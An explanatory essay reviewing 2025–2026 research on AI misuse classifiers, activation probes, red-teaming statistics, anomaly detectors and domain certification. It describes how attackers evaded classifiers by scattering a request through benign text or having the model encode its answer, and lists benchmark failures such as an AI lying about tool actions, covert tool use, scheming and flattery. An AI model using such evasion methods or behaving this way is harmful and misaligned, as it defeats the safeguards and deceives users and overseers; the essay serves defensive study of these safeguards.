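*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack that got past the 2025 design. In one, attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless text, and the input classifier did not recognise the request. In the other, they had the chatbot disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who knew the question. The output classifier missed the disguised answers because it did not receive the question.

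Such attacks also make the chatbot's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of advanced science questions, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues did not find this reassuring, because the large difference between the two means attackers can probably find other attacks that do less damage.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the user's message and then keeps reading as the chatbot writes its answer. The existing input classifier did this job well, so no new training method was needed. The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing power than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to read every answer as well as every question.

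### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce the computation required, Cunningham and colleagues added a smaller classifier that reads every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the large classifier, which decides whether to block them. This arrangement is called a cascade.

Suppose the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the small one uses a third of a unit. If the small one passes 10% of traffic to the large one, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. Cunningham and colleagues report roughly these proportions. Their whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade, because an updated version of the large classifier had cut compute threefold by itself.

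The small classifier can raise many false alarms without much harm, because a flag only leads to a second check. But any attack it misses never reaches the large classifier, so the cascade's recall can't exceed that of its first stage. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their own collection.

### Using the chatbot's own activations

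The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe. For each token that the chatbot reads or writes, the probe computes a score from the activations in all the chatbot's layers and converts it into a probability of harm:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

p_t = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W is a list of learned weights (one per activation), and b is a learned constant. A score of 0 means a 50% probability of harm, and higher scores mean a higher probability.

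The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the chatbot has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe this simple makes mistakes on individual words, so the researchers average its score over the latest 16 tokens:

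z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) ÷ 16

If one odd token scores 10 and the 15 tokens before it each score −3, the average is about −2.2, and the probe doesn't flag the text. A harmful passage raises many scores in a row, which raises the average. In use, the system replaces this simple average with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it only has to store one number.

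Training raised another difficulty. Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

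w_t = e^(z̄_t) ÷ (the sum of e^(z̄) over all positions)

loss = the sum over all positions of w_t × error_t

The error at a position is −log p_t if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − p_t) if it is harmless, using the averaged scores. For example, a harmful exchange might have just two positions, an innocent opening that scores −4 and a harmful ending that scores 2. The errors are about 4.02 and 0.13. Their unweighted average is 2.07, mostly because the probe correctly rated the opening as harmless. The weighted loss is only 0.14, because the ending gets 99.8% of the weight. If the same scores came from a harmless exchange, the weights would be the same but the loss would be about 2.1. The loss is therefore small when the probe gives a low score before the harm begins and large when it raises a false alarm, which is what an operator needs when a single flag can cut off an answer.

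The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in a set of about 7,000 exchanges saved from red-teaming. It did nearly as well as a guard model built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe performed worse without the averaging or the weighting, and when it read fewer layers.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model, and the two scores are then combined:

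final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard model score

If the probe scores an exchange at 3 and the guard model scores it at −2, the final score is 0.75. With a threshold of 0, the system would block this exchange, which the guard model alone would have let through.

### Probes at other companies

Google DeepMind also uses probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led to probes in the public versions of the company's Gemini chatbot, where they are used to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the researchers' cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases, which have very high or very low scores, and a language model is used only for the uncertain ones in between. The cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

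Kramár and colleagues' probes had trouble with long inputs. If a probe averages its scores over a whole text, 20 harmful tokens that score 5 have little effect among 9,980 harmless ones that score −3, and the average is −2.98. Designs that use the highest score, or the highest average over a short stretch, worked better. The researchers avoided training on long texts because it would have cost over ten times as much.

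Reflection AI, another AI developer, added a memory of earlier tokens to its probe. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained it with a version of Cunningham and colleagues' weighted loss. They labelled each request, action or explanation separately instead of giving the whole conversation one label. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and Kimi K3, a language model reading the text, caught 72.7%, when both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. The probe had trained on more than a million labelled passages, so its lead may come as much from that training as from using activations.

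### How much the red-teaming proves

Anthropic tested four systems by paying people to attack them. In each test, an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results. The 95% ranges are calculated from their counts, assuming that discoveries are independent random events.

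| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% range | Traffic refused | Compute, old system = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
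| Probe and guard model | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system has the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. But one discovery in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, and the upper end is higher than the old system's measured rate. If the old and final systems were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities would be found in the final system.

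The evidence for reading both sides of an exchange is somewhat better. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old system. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in their favour 4% to 5% of the time. That calculation slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because red-teamers build on their own earlier attempts, so their discoveries aren't really independent.

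The tests also used three different versions of Claude. For the last two tests, Anthropic replaced half the questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on every question. The marking schemes should have made attacking easier. The lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that worked on only six questions, and it is hard to tell which effect was larger.

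The saving in compute is much more certain. The final system uses 3.5% of the computing power of the old one, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that it would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. This is the strongest part of the case, because a check that needs so little compute can run on every exchange, and the system is not obviously weaker than those that use far more.

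Refusals fell by less than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, using the 0.38% rate from the 2025 study as the baseline. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the old system on live traffic, it refused 0.073% of that traffic, so the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

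A rate of 0.05% is still low, and most users will never be wrongly refused. But requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are presumably far rarer than one exchange in 2,000, so most of the exchanges the system blocks must be harmless.

Paid volunteers may also not be the most capable attackers. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The volunteers had found none that answered all eight questions. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounty hunters on three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, using eight questions for each. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the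 bounties had taken weeks to months. The rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries therefore reflects how hard the system was for those participants to break, and someone with better tools could find more vulnerabilities.

### When a second layer helps

Supporters of classifiers often compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice covers. This works only if the holes are in different places. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks, and the system blocks an exchange if either one flags it. If the misses are independent, both layers miss 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks. If the layers miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and the system still misses 10%. In between, the share is

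1% + 9% × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the system misses 5.5%, more than five times what the independent calculation promises.

Two guard models that learned from the same examples and read the same text are likely to make many of the same mistakes. A probe may make different mistakes because it reads the chatbot's activations. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by ranking jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious according to each detector. The two guard models' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with a guard model's, although all three detectors had trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe with a guard model also stopped more attacks than averaging the two guard models. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they tested on, which makes every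 pair look better than it is, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the guard model.

This is good evidence that the probe adds something. It doesn't show that the two detectors fail independently, so multiplying their miss rates would still overstate the protection.

The 2025 system also benefits from combining different layers. On a sample of prompts from the first red-teaming exercise, Sharma and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 14% for Claude with only its safety training. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier thus stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other two layers, so the layers do not all fail on the same inputs.

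Extra layers raise false alarms when any one of them can block an exchange. If two layers each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges, together they block up to 0.2%. A strict cascade, which blocks only when both layers flag an exchange, misses more attacks instead. Two layers with 90% recall would together catch only 81% of attacks if their misses were independent, and 90% if they missed the same ones. Independent misses therefore lower recall when both layers must agree, although they raise it when either can block. Anthropic's final system falls between these two designs. Its probe passes on about 110 times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses, so the first stage should miss few attacks. The system then averages two scores that tend to make different errors.

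A layer of defence can also act after the chatbot has answered. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have Claude write a short safety assessment of each conversation right after it responds. At a 1% false positive rate, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which makes its own mistakes. The assessments also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so the assessments and those methods apparently miss different cases.

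This arithmetic applies only to attacks that were not chosen to defeat the whole system. An attacker who can keep trying will look for inputs that every layer misses, and a low average correlation doesn't rule them out. Kramár and colleagues found that their improvements to probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

### Updating a classifier in service

Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gives some idea of how quickly a company can change its classifiers. Soon after the release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June it placed export controls on the model. By 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also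 flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Fixing false alarms took longer. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model, because it did not yet have a classifier that could separate dangerous biology from the rest. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that its writer was moved to the weaker model after asking "What is protein?" Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules with expert advice, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. This cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

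The claim that operators can retrain a guard model in days is too optimistic for these cases, which took from two weeks to several weeks. That is still fast, and Anthropic did not have to retrain Fable 5 itself. The claim that a guard model leaves the chatbot's abilities untouched is true of the weights, but users can still lose access to those abilities, as a biologist does when all their questions go to a weaker model. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it plans to keep blocking some legitimate security work until it can limit access to known good actors.

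A guard model also protects only the traffic that passes through it. During the 2025 red-teaming, Sharma and colleagues found that a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Safety training would have remained in place during both failures, which is a good reason not to rely on classifiers alone. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models on 30 November so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

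### Weapons are an easier target than insults

Anthropic's red-teaming covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and the studies from Google DeepMind and Reflection AI covered cyberattacks. None of them tested whether these systems stop insults, threats or hate. The method could extend to such abuse, since an operator can write a rule against racial slurs as easily as one against nerve agents. But there are several reasons to expect worse results.

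Anthropic's tests set a high bar for attackers. Because someone building a weapon needs many detailed and correct answers, Anthropic counted a vulnerability as high-risk only when an attack answered at least six of eight questions. A system that blocks nearly every universal jailbreak may still let through many single answers. These matter little to someone building a weapon, but one sentence is enough for someone who wants a screenshot of a chatbot insulting a minority.

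Insults are also harder to define. Chemists can largely agree on which steps lead to a nerve agent, but whether a joke is demeaning depends on who tells it, to whom, and what was said before. A constitution could list examples, and an exchange classifier would at least have the earlier messages, which help in judging a reply such as "I agree with you!" to a hateful message. People would still disagree about many of the labels.

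Ordinary conversation is also full of swearing, teasing and quoted abuse, while very little of it resembles the synthesis of a restricted chemical. Harmless messages are therefore much harder to tell apart from abusive ones, and a classifier has to flag more of them to catch the same share of abuse. Results for broader guard models are consistent with this. Iris Content Guard caught most harmful responses at a 5% false positive limit, which is 100 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final system refuses, although the two figures come from very different samples. Even a broad guard model is built to detect only the harms its makers listed, so it may miss a failure that nobody thought to include.

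## The case for flagging unfamiliar and off-topic answers

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a guard model can miss when an attack is unfamiliar. Meta's Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 harmful requests written in plain language. When the researchers disguised the same requests with three classes of jailbreak that Llama Guard had not been trained on, it blocked only 50%, 20% and 12%.

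Nobody can list every kind of abuse in advance, but an operator can describe what is normal and treat everything else as suspect. An anomaly detector learns from harmless exchanges and flags new ones that differ too much from them. Limiting the chatbot to one subject is a narrower version of the same idea. The operator of a chatbot that answers tax questions can block everything unrelated to tax, including kinds of abuse that nobody thought of.

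*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest form of this argument. It claims that a jailbreak has to depart from ordinary language to work, so a detector trained only on safe prompts will flag it. Developers would then no longer have to collect each new attack and retrain against it.

Many unusual messages are harmless, and a fraudster can ask for help in ordinary English. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an anomaly detector to the guard model. The combined system can flag an exchange because it looks harmful or because it looks unfamiliar.

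### Two ways to score unfamiliarity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(the sum of log p_n) ÷ N)

N is the number of tokens, and p_n is the probability the model gave the nth token after reading the ones before it. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.8, as if the model were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Changing the middle two probabilities to 0.01 and 0.02 raises the perplexity to about 14. Feng and colleagues fine-tune a language model on safe conversations so that conversations unlike these get a high perplexity.

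A few strange words barely change a text's perplexity, just as they barely change the score of a probe that averages over the whole text. Suppose 95 tokens in a 100-token text have a probability of 0.5 and five have a probability of 0.001. The perplexity is 2.7, compared with 2.0 if all 100 had a probability of 0.5. A text that is mildly odd throughout, with every token at a probability of 0.25, has a perplexity of 4.0.

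Mahalanobis distance uses a network's activations instead of its predictions:

D(a) = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

In this formula, a is the list of activations for the new exchange and μ is the average list for normal exchanges. The matrix Σ describes how much each activation normally varies and which ones rise and fall together. Suppose there are two activations, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An exchange with activations of 2 and 2 is as far from the average in a straight line as one with 2 and −2. But the first gets a distance of 2.1 and the second gets 8.9, because the two activations usually rise and fall together.

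This adjustment made a large difference when Ganguly and colleagues compared whole-text embeddings of 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. A randomly chosen toxic text was further from the average than a randomly chosen safe one 94.4% of the time by Mahalanobis distance, and 73.3% of the time by straight-line distance.

### Seven failures the monitors had not seen

It is hard to test whether a guard model can catch new kinds of failure, because companies train their guard models on enormous collections of known ones. If researchers invented a new kind, developers would soon add it to the next model's training. Feng and colleagues got around this by leaving seven known kinds of failure out of the 85,164 conversations they used to train their own monitors, then testing the monitors on those seven. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

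The monitors are built on language models whose original training on web text probably included descriptions of such failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because models learn what counts as unsafe mostly from later training. They also used a judge model to search the training data for the excluded failures. It found very few of most kinds, but it matched 7.8% of the guard model's training conversations to the description of "controlling" behaviour, in which a chatbot nudges the user towards self-damaging choices. The researchers attribute most of these matches to errors by the judge. If some were real, the monitors' high recall on that failure is less impressive.

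To combine the two kinds of monitor, the researchers add their scores:

combined score = guard model score + λ × anomaly score

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm, without tuning it on the seven unseen failures. They set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

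| Unseen failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about what a software tool did | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Using tools behind the user's back | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to hide a harmful aim | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
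| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7% with both anomaly scores. Those averages cover seven unseen failures and one set of familiar harms, on which every version in the table scored about 91%. On the unseen failures alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

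The gain on jailbreaks is the best evidence in this study for anomaly detection as a defence against abuse. The guard model missed more than half of the jailbreaks, while the combined monitor missed 30%. Five guard models together did no better than one, because their scores were highly correlated. The anomaly scores evidently add information that more guard models of the same kind do not.

No version caught even 10% of the three kinds of failure involving tools and code. Averaging makes perplexity less useful here, because a lie about a tool may take up only a few words of a long and otherwise normal conversation. Perplexity helped much more with flattery, which tends to fill the whole answer.

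The benefit also shrinks when the operator tolerates fewer false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding both scores raised the published average by only about two points, from 33.7% to 35.5%. Differences this small are uncertain, because the test had 2,160 familiar safe conversations and a 0.5% limit allows only about 11 of them above the threshold. A chatbot with one abusive exchange in 10,000 would need a false positive rate far below 0.5% for most of its flags to be right, and nobody has shown that anomaly scores help at such low rates.

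### Larger models and more varied training

Feng and colleagues also found that adding anomaly scores to a small guard model can improve detection more than making it 20 times larger. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, a guard model with 1.5 billion weights and both anomaly scores caught 29.9% of the unseen failures on average, compared with 28.5% for one with 32 billion weights and no anomaly scores. Both kinds of monitor improved as the models grew.

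The result doesn't hold for Gemma. Its smallest model, with 2 billion weights, caught 27.4% with both scores, while the largest, with 27 billion, caught 32.9% without them. Adding both scores to the largest model raised its recall by less than half a percentage point. The researchers suspect they trained that model poorly, because they used the same settings for every size. They may be right, but the Qwen results are still the only good evidence that anomaly scores remain useful in larger models.

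MOOD may underrate guard models because it gives them too little training data. Commercial guard models train on far more kinds of failure, and enough variety might teach them to recognise new ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the seven failures to the training data. For each failure, they trained one guard model on the other six together. They compared it with six separate guard models, each trained on just one of the other six, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. Both arrangements benefit when the failure being tested resembles one of the other six, so if the single model did better, the variety itself must have helped.

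| Unseen failure | Original guard model | Any of six separate models | One model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Lying about what a software tool did | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Using tools behind the user's back | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming to hide a harmful aim | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
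| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Varied training clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use but made little difference elsewhere, and Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on it. Their results are more favourable to varied training than that conclusion implies. The six separate models had an unfair advantage over the single model because each was allowed a 1% false positive rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations. The single model also averaged 51.8% recall on the seven failures, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both anomaly scores.

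An operator who can get examples of more kinds of abuse should train on them first, then use anomaly scores to catch the kinds those examples don't cover. Some abuse may still get past both methods, since each caught less than 2% of insecure code.

### Harmless people who look unfamiliar

The strongest objection to anomaly detection comes from the same benchmark. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, a language absent from the monitors' training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added. An operator who blocked every flagged answer would have made the chatbot almost unusable in Swahili.

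That same combination of guard model and Mahalanobis distance caught 1.8% of the insecure code, a harmful change of behaviour, although it reacted strongly to a harmless change of language. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a network's activations can blur distinctions that made no difference in its training. The detector can only measure distance in the features that the network represents.

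The researchers reply that developers can quickly train the detector to accept harmless conversations of an unfamiliar kind. After they added 20 safe Swahili conversations to its training data, it flagged 7.6% of the remaining safe Swahili conversations, and its average recall on harmful conversations did not fall. That is a big improvement for little effort, though 7.6% is still far above the 1% rate for familiar users.

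The fix also works only for a group that somebody has noticed. Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 harmless exchanges, and 1,000 of them are in a language new to the detector. If the detector flags 98.4% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall false positive rate is about 1.1%. An operator watching only that rate would not notice that one group had lost almost all use of the service. The next group might be speakers of another language, people who write in dialect or workers who paste in unusual documents. Each group would probably be blocked until it complained, unless the operator breaks down false alarms by language and type of use, or sends flagged exchanges to a reviewer instead of blocking them.

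Making Swahili look normal may also weaken security, because harmful requests in Swahili then look more normal too. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't measure how much protection the 20 samples remove.

Ganguly and colleagues report results that seem to contradict all this. Their detector learned from about 40,000 safe prompts, which they describe as English, yet they say it works consistently in more than 14 languages. It uses three embedding models to compare each new prompt with its nearest neighbours among the safe ones. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts when set to catch 95% of the offensive ones, compared with 75.2% for the best rival.

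The choice of safe prompts may explain the difference. The harmful texts in each test came from the benchmark, but the safe ones came from the same instruction collections that the detector was trained on. Tweets read very differently from instructions, so a detector could do well by telling the two apart without recognising anything offensive. If the tests in other languages were built the same way, a detector that flagged everything except English would have excelled at them. MOOD's Swahili test avoids this problem because its unfamiliar conversations are harmless.

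### Updating the detector after release

If the reply to false alarms is to update the monitor, an operator would like to do it automatically. Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard for this, with Transurban, a toll-road company that runs a customer service chatbot. It is a small guard model, with 137 million weights, that also measures how unfamiliar each request is. It calculates the Mahalanobis distance from the average safe request and from the average unsafe one, and takes the smaller:

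d_min = min(D_safe, D_unsafe)

An ordinary harmful request therefore counts as familiar, and the guard model handles it as usual. A request far from both averages triggers an update, which changes only a small number of added weights so that the model retains its earlier training.

The detector flagged 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds as unfamiliar. Its precision of 96.8% implies that it also flagged about 3.5% of 954 ordinary requests. However, the researchers had included 17,176 known jailbreaks in its training to separate such prompts from normal ones, so the test doesn't show that training on ordinary requests alone is enough.

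AdaptiveGuard then learned from examples of each new kind of jailbreak. It typically reached its best performance after two, compared with four for Llama Guard, although the hardest kind took AdaptiveGuard 38. Its performance on ordinary requests hardly changed.

Every prompt in this stream of updates was an attack, so the model could safely learn to treat anything unfamiliar as unsafe. Real traffic would also contain harmless unfamiliar prompts. If Swahili speakers had appeared in the stream and nobody had checked the labels, the same process would have taught the guard model to block them permanently. Feng and colleagues' remedy requires someone to confirm that the new conversations are harmless, and AdaptiveGuard's speed does not remove the need for that check.

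### Keeping a chatbot to its subject

Most chatbots run with a system prompt, instructions from the developer that the user doesn't see, such as "answer questions about healthcare policy". When a chatbot has a narrow purpose, this prompt already describes normal traffic, so the operator doesn't have to work out what it looks like. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, trained classifiers to judge whether a user's message is relevant to the system prompt it comes with. Because the system prompt is part of the input, one classifier can serve many chatbots.

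Chua and colleagues wanted a classifier that could detect off-topic messages when a chatbot launched, before any real users had written to it. They used a language model to generate more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of them off-topic, much as Anthropic generated examples from its written rules. On pairs held out from training, the better of their classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.99. Instructing GPT-4o to refuse off-topic questions gave 0.95, and comparing the prompt and message with a standard measure of text similarity gave 0.59.

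The classifiers were not trained specifically to detect harm, but they flagged most harmful requests when those requests were paired with randomly chosen system prompts. One classifier flagged 99% of the requests from HarmBench and 86% of a set written for Singapore. The other, which had done better on the invented pairs, flagged 83% and 74%. These figures are encouraging for a chatbot with a narrow subject, such as parking permits, because few harmful requests would be on topic. But a classifier can flag such requests just for being off-topic, as it might a request for a cake recipe, so high recall on mismatched pairs is weak evidence that it would catch harmful requests that fit the chatbot's subject.

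The agency has used the off-topic classifiers internally since September 2024. Chua and colleagues note that they focused on English, that invented messages may differ from real ones, and that they have not yet extended the method to multi-turn conversations. The method also does not help a general assistant, because almost no request to it is off-topic.

GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the British government's published guidance, checks the answer as well as the question. Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) explains that the team added the answer check because red-teaming had exposed problems that it didn't think it could solve by rewriting the instructions. The team considered a separate model call for each rule, which would have been easier to understand but slower and more expensive. With a deadline approaching, it chose a single call to GPT-4o that checked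 every rule at once. It worried most about false alarms, and it accepted some missed abuse because the first trial was closed to the public.

DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat* reports that by October 2025 a language model was checking every answer for unwanted advice, tone, language and quality, and users saw only the answers that passed. The government wants the chatbot to explain pension rules without advising people on their own pensions. The document also says that security testers found the system resilient overall but could not guarantee that every jailbreak would fail.

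In May 2026 the service began opening to all users of the GOV.UK app. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a further step that sorts incoming messages into greetings, requests for advice and real questions, and gives each a suitable reply. The team calls the balance between safety and natural conversation "an ongoing tension". Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 73% of app users surveyed after a trial called it useful, so the product evidently remained useful despite its strict limits. These accounts are evidence that a public service can run such a system, but they give no recall or false positive rate for the checks, so they are not evidence that it stops most abuse.

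### Judging the question and answer together

Many messages make sense only alongside their answers. Someone who asks how to "kill a child" may be a programmer, because programmers call a program started by another program a child. The chatbot's reply usually makes the meaning obvious. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) therefore converts both the prompt and the response into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and joins them into a single list, Z.

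The operator first names a kind of exchange to block, such as "harmful or illegal". A language model writes 200 prompts that fit the label and 200 that don't, and then answers them. Tint fits a bell-shaped distribution to each group and compares how well the two explain a new exchange:

Λ(Z) = log [p₊(Z) ÷ p₋(Z)]

Here p₊ comes from the exchanges that fit the label and p₋ from the others. If both groups are equally common, a Λ of 4.6 means a 99% probability that the exchange fits the label. PROOD recalculates this probability after each token of the answer and stops as soon as it rises above 99% or falls below 1%.

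On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, PROOD reached an F1 score of 0.934, compared with 0.871 for the best earlier method. At a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful requests, it wrongly flagged 2.1% of harmless ones, compared with 7.8%. Tint suggests that using the answers helped because attackers can disguise a prompt more easily than the reply it produces. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the comparison changes more than one thing at once.

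PROOD is closer to a guard model than to an anomaly detector, since it needs a label and examples for each thing it should catch. It can adopt a new label quickly, but somebody has to think of the label first. In Tint's tests, it classified each exchange within the first 20 tokens and let it through if the result was still uncertain, so an answer that began politely and turned abusive in its second paragraph could pass.

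### A limit that holds for every prompt

All the detectors so far come with test results, and a new attack may make those results out of date. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a mathematical guarantee instead. They write L(y | x) for the probability that a chatbot L gives the answer y to the prompt x. If F is the set of forbidden answers outside the chatbot's subject, the chatbot has a domain certificate at level ε when

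L(y | x) ≤ ε, for every prompt x and every answer y in F.

"Every prompt" includes every jailbreak that anyone will ever write. To get such a guarantee, Emde and colleagues add a second, much smaller language model, which they call the guide. They train it from scratch on text about the permitted subject and nothing else, so it gives a very low probability to text about anything different. Their method, VALID, works as follows:

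1. The chatbot writes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. VALID calculates L(y | x), the answer's probability according to the chatbot, and G(y), its probability according to the guide. The guide never sees the prompt.
3. If log₂ [L(y | x) ÷ G(y)] ≤ kN, where k is a threshold that the operator sets, the user gets the answer.
4. Otherwise the chatbot tries again, up to T times in all, and then declines.

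If k is 2, an answer passes when the chatbot gives each token, on average, at most 2² = 4 times the probability that the guide gives it. If the chatbot gives each token of a medical answer a probability of 0.1 and the guide gives it 0.05, the ratio is 2 and the answer passes. If the chatbot also gives each token of an answer about tax fraud 0.1 but the guide gives it only 0.01, the ratio is 10 and VALID rejects the answer.

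The guarantee follows directly from step 3. An answer can pass only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the chance that any one attempt produces it and gets it through is no higher than that. With T attempts, the chance is at most T times as large. If M is the whole system,

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no choice of prompt can raise the limit. A jailbreak that makes the forbidden answer likely also makes the ratio too high, so VALID rejects the answer. In the example above, the limit for a ten-token answer about tax fraud, with one attempt, is 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about one in 100 trillion.

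This is a much stronger kind of guarantee than a low attack success rate, but it covers less than it seems to. It limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately, and there are a great many ways to word a forbidden answer. The limits for a trillion ten-token answers like the one in the example would add up to about 1%, but for a thousand trillion they would add up to more than 100%, which rules out nothing. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the total in practice, and instead check the certificate on a finite sample of off-topic text.

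The limits are also weak for short answers, and insults can be very short. With the same figures, a forbidden answer of two tokens has a limit of 0.16%, or one in 625.

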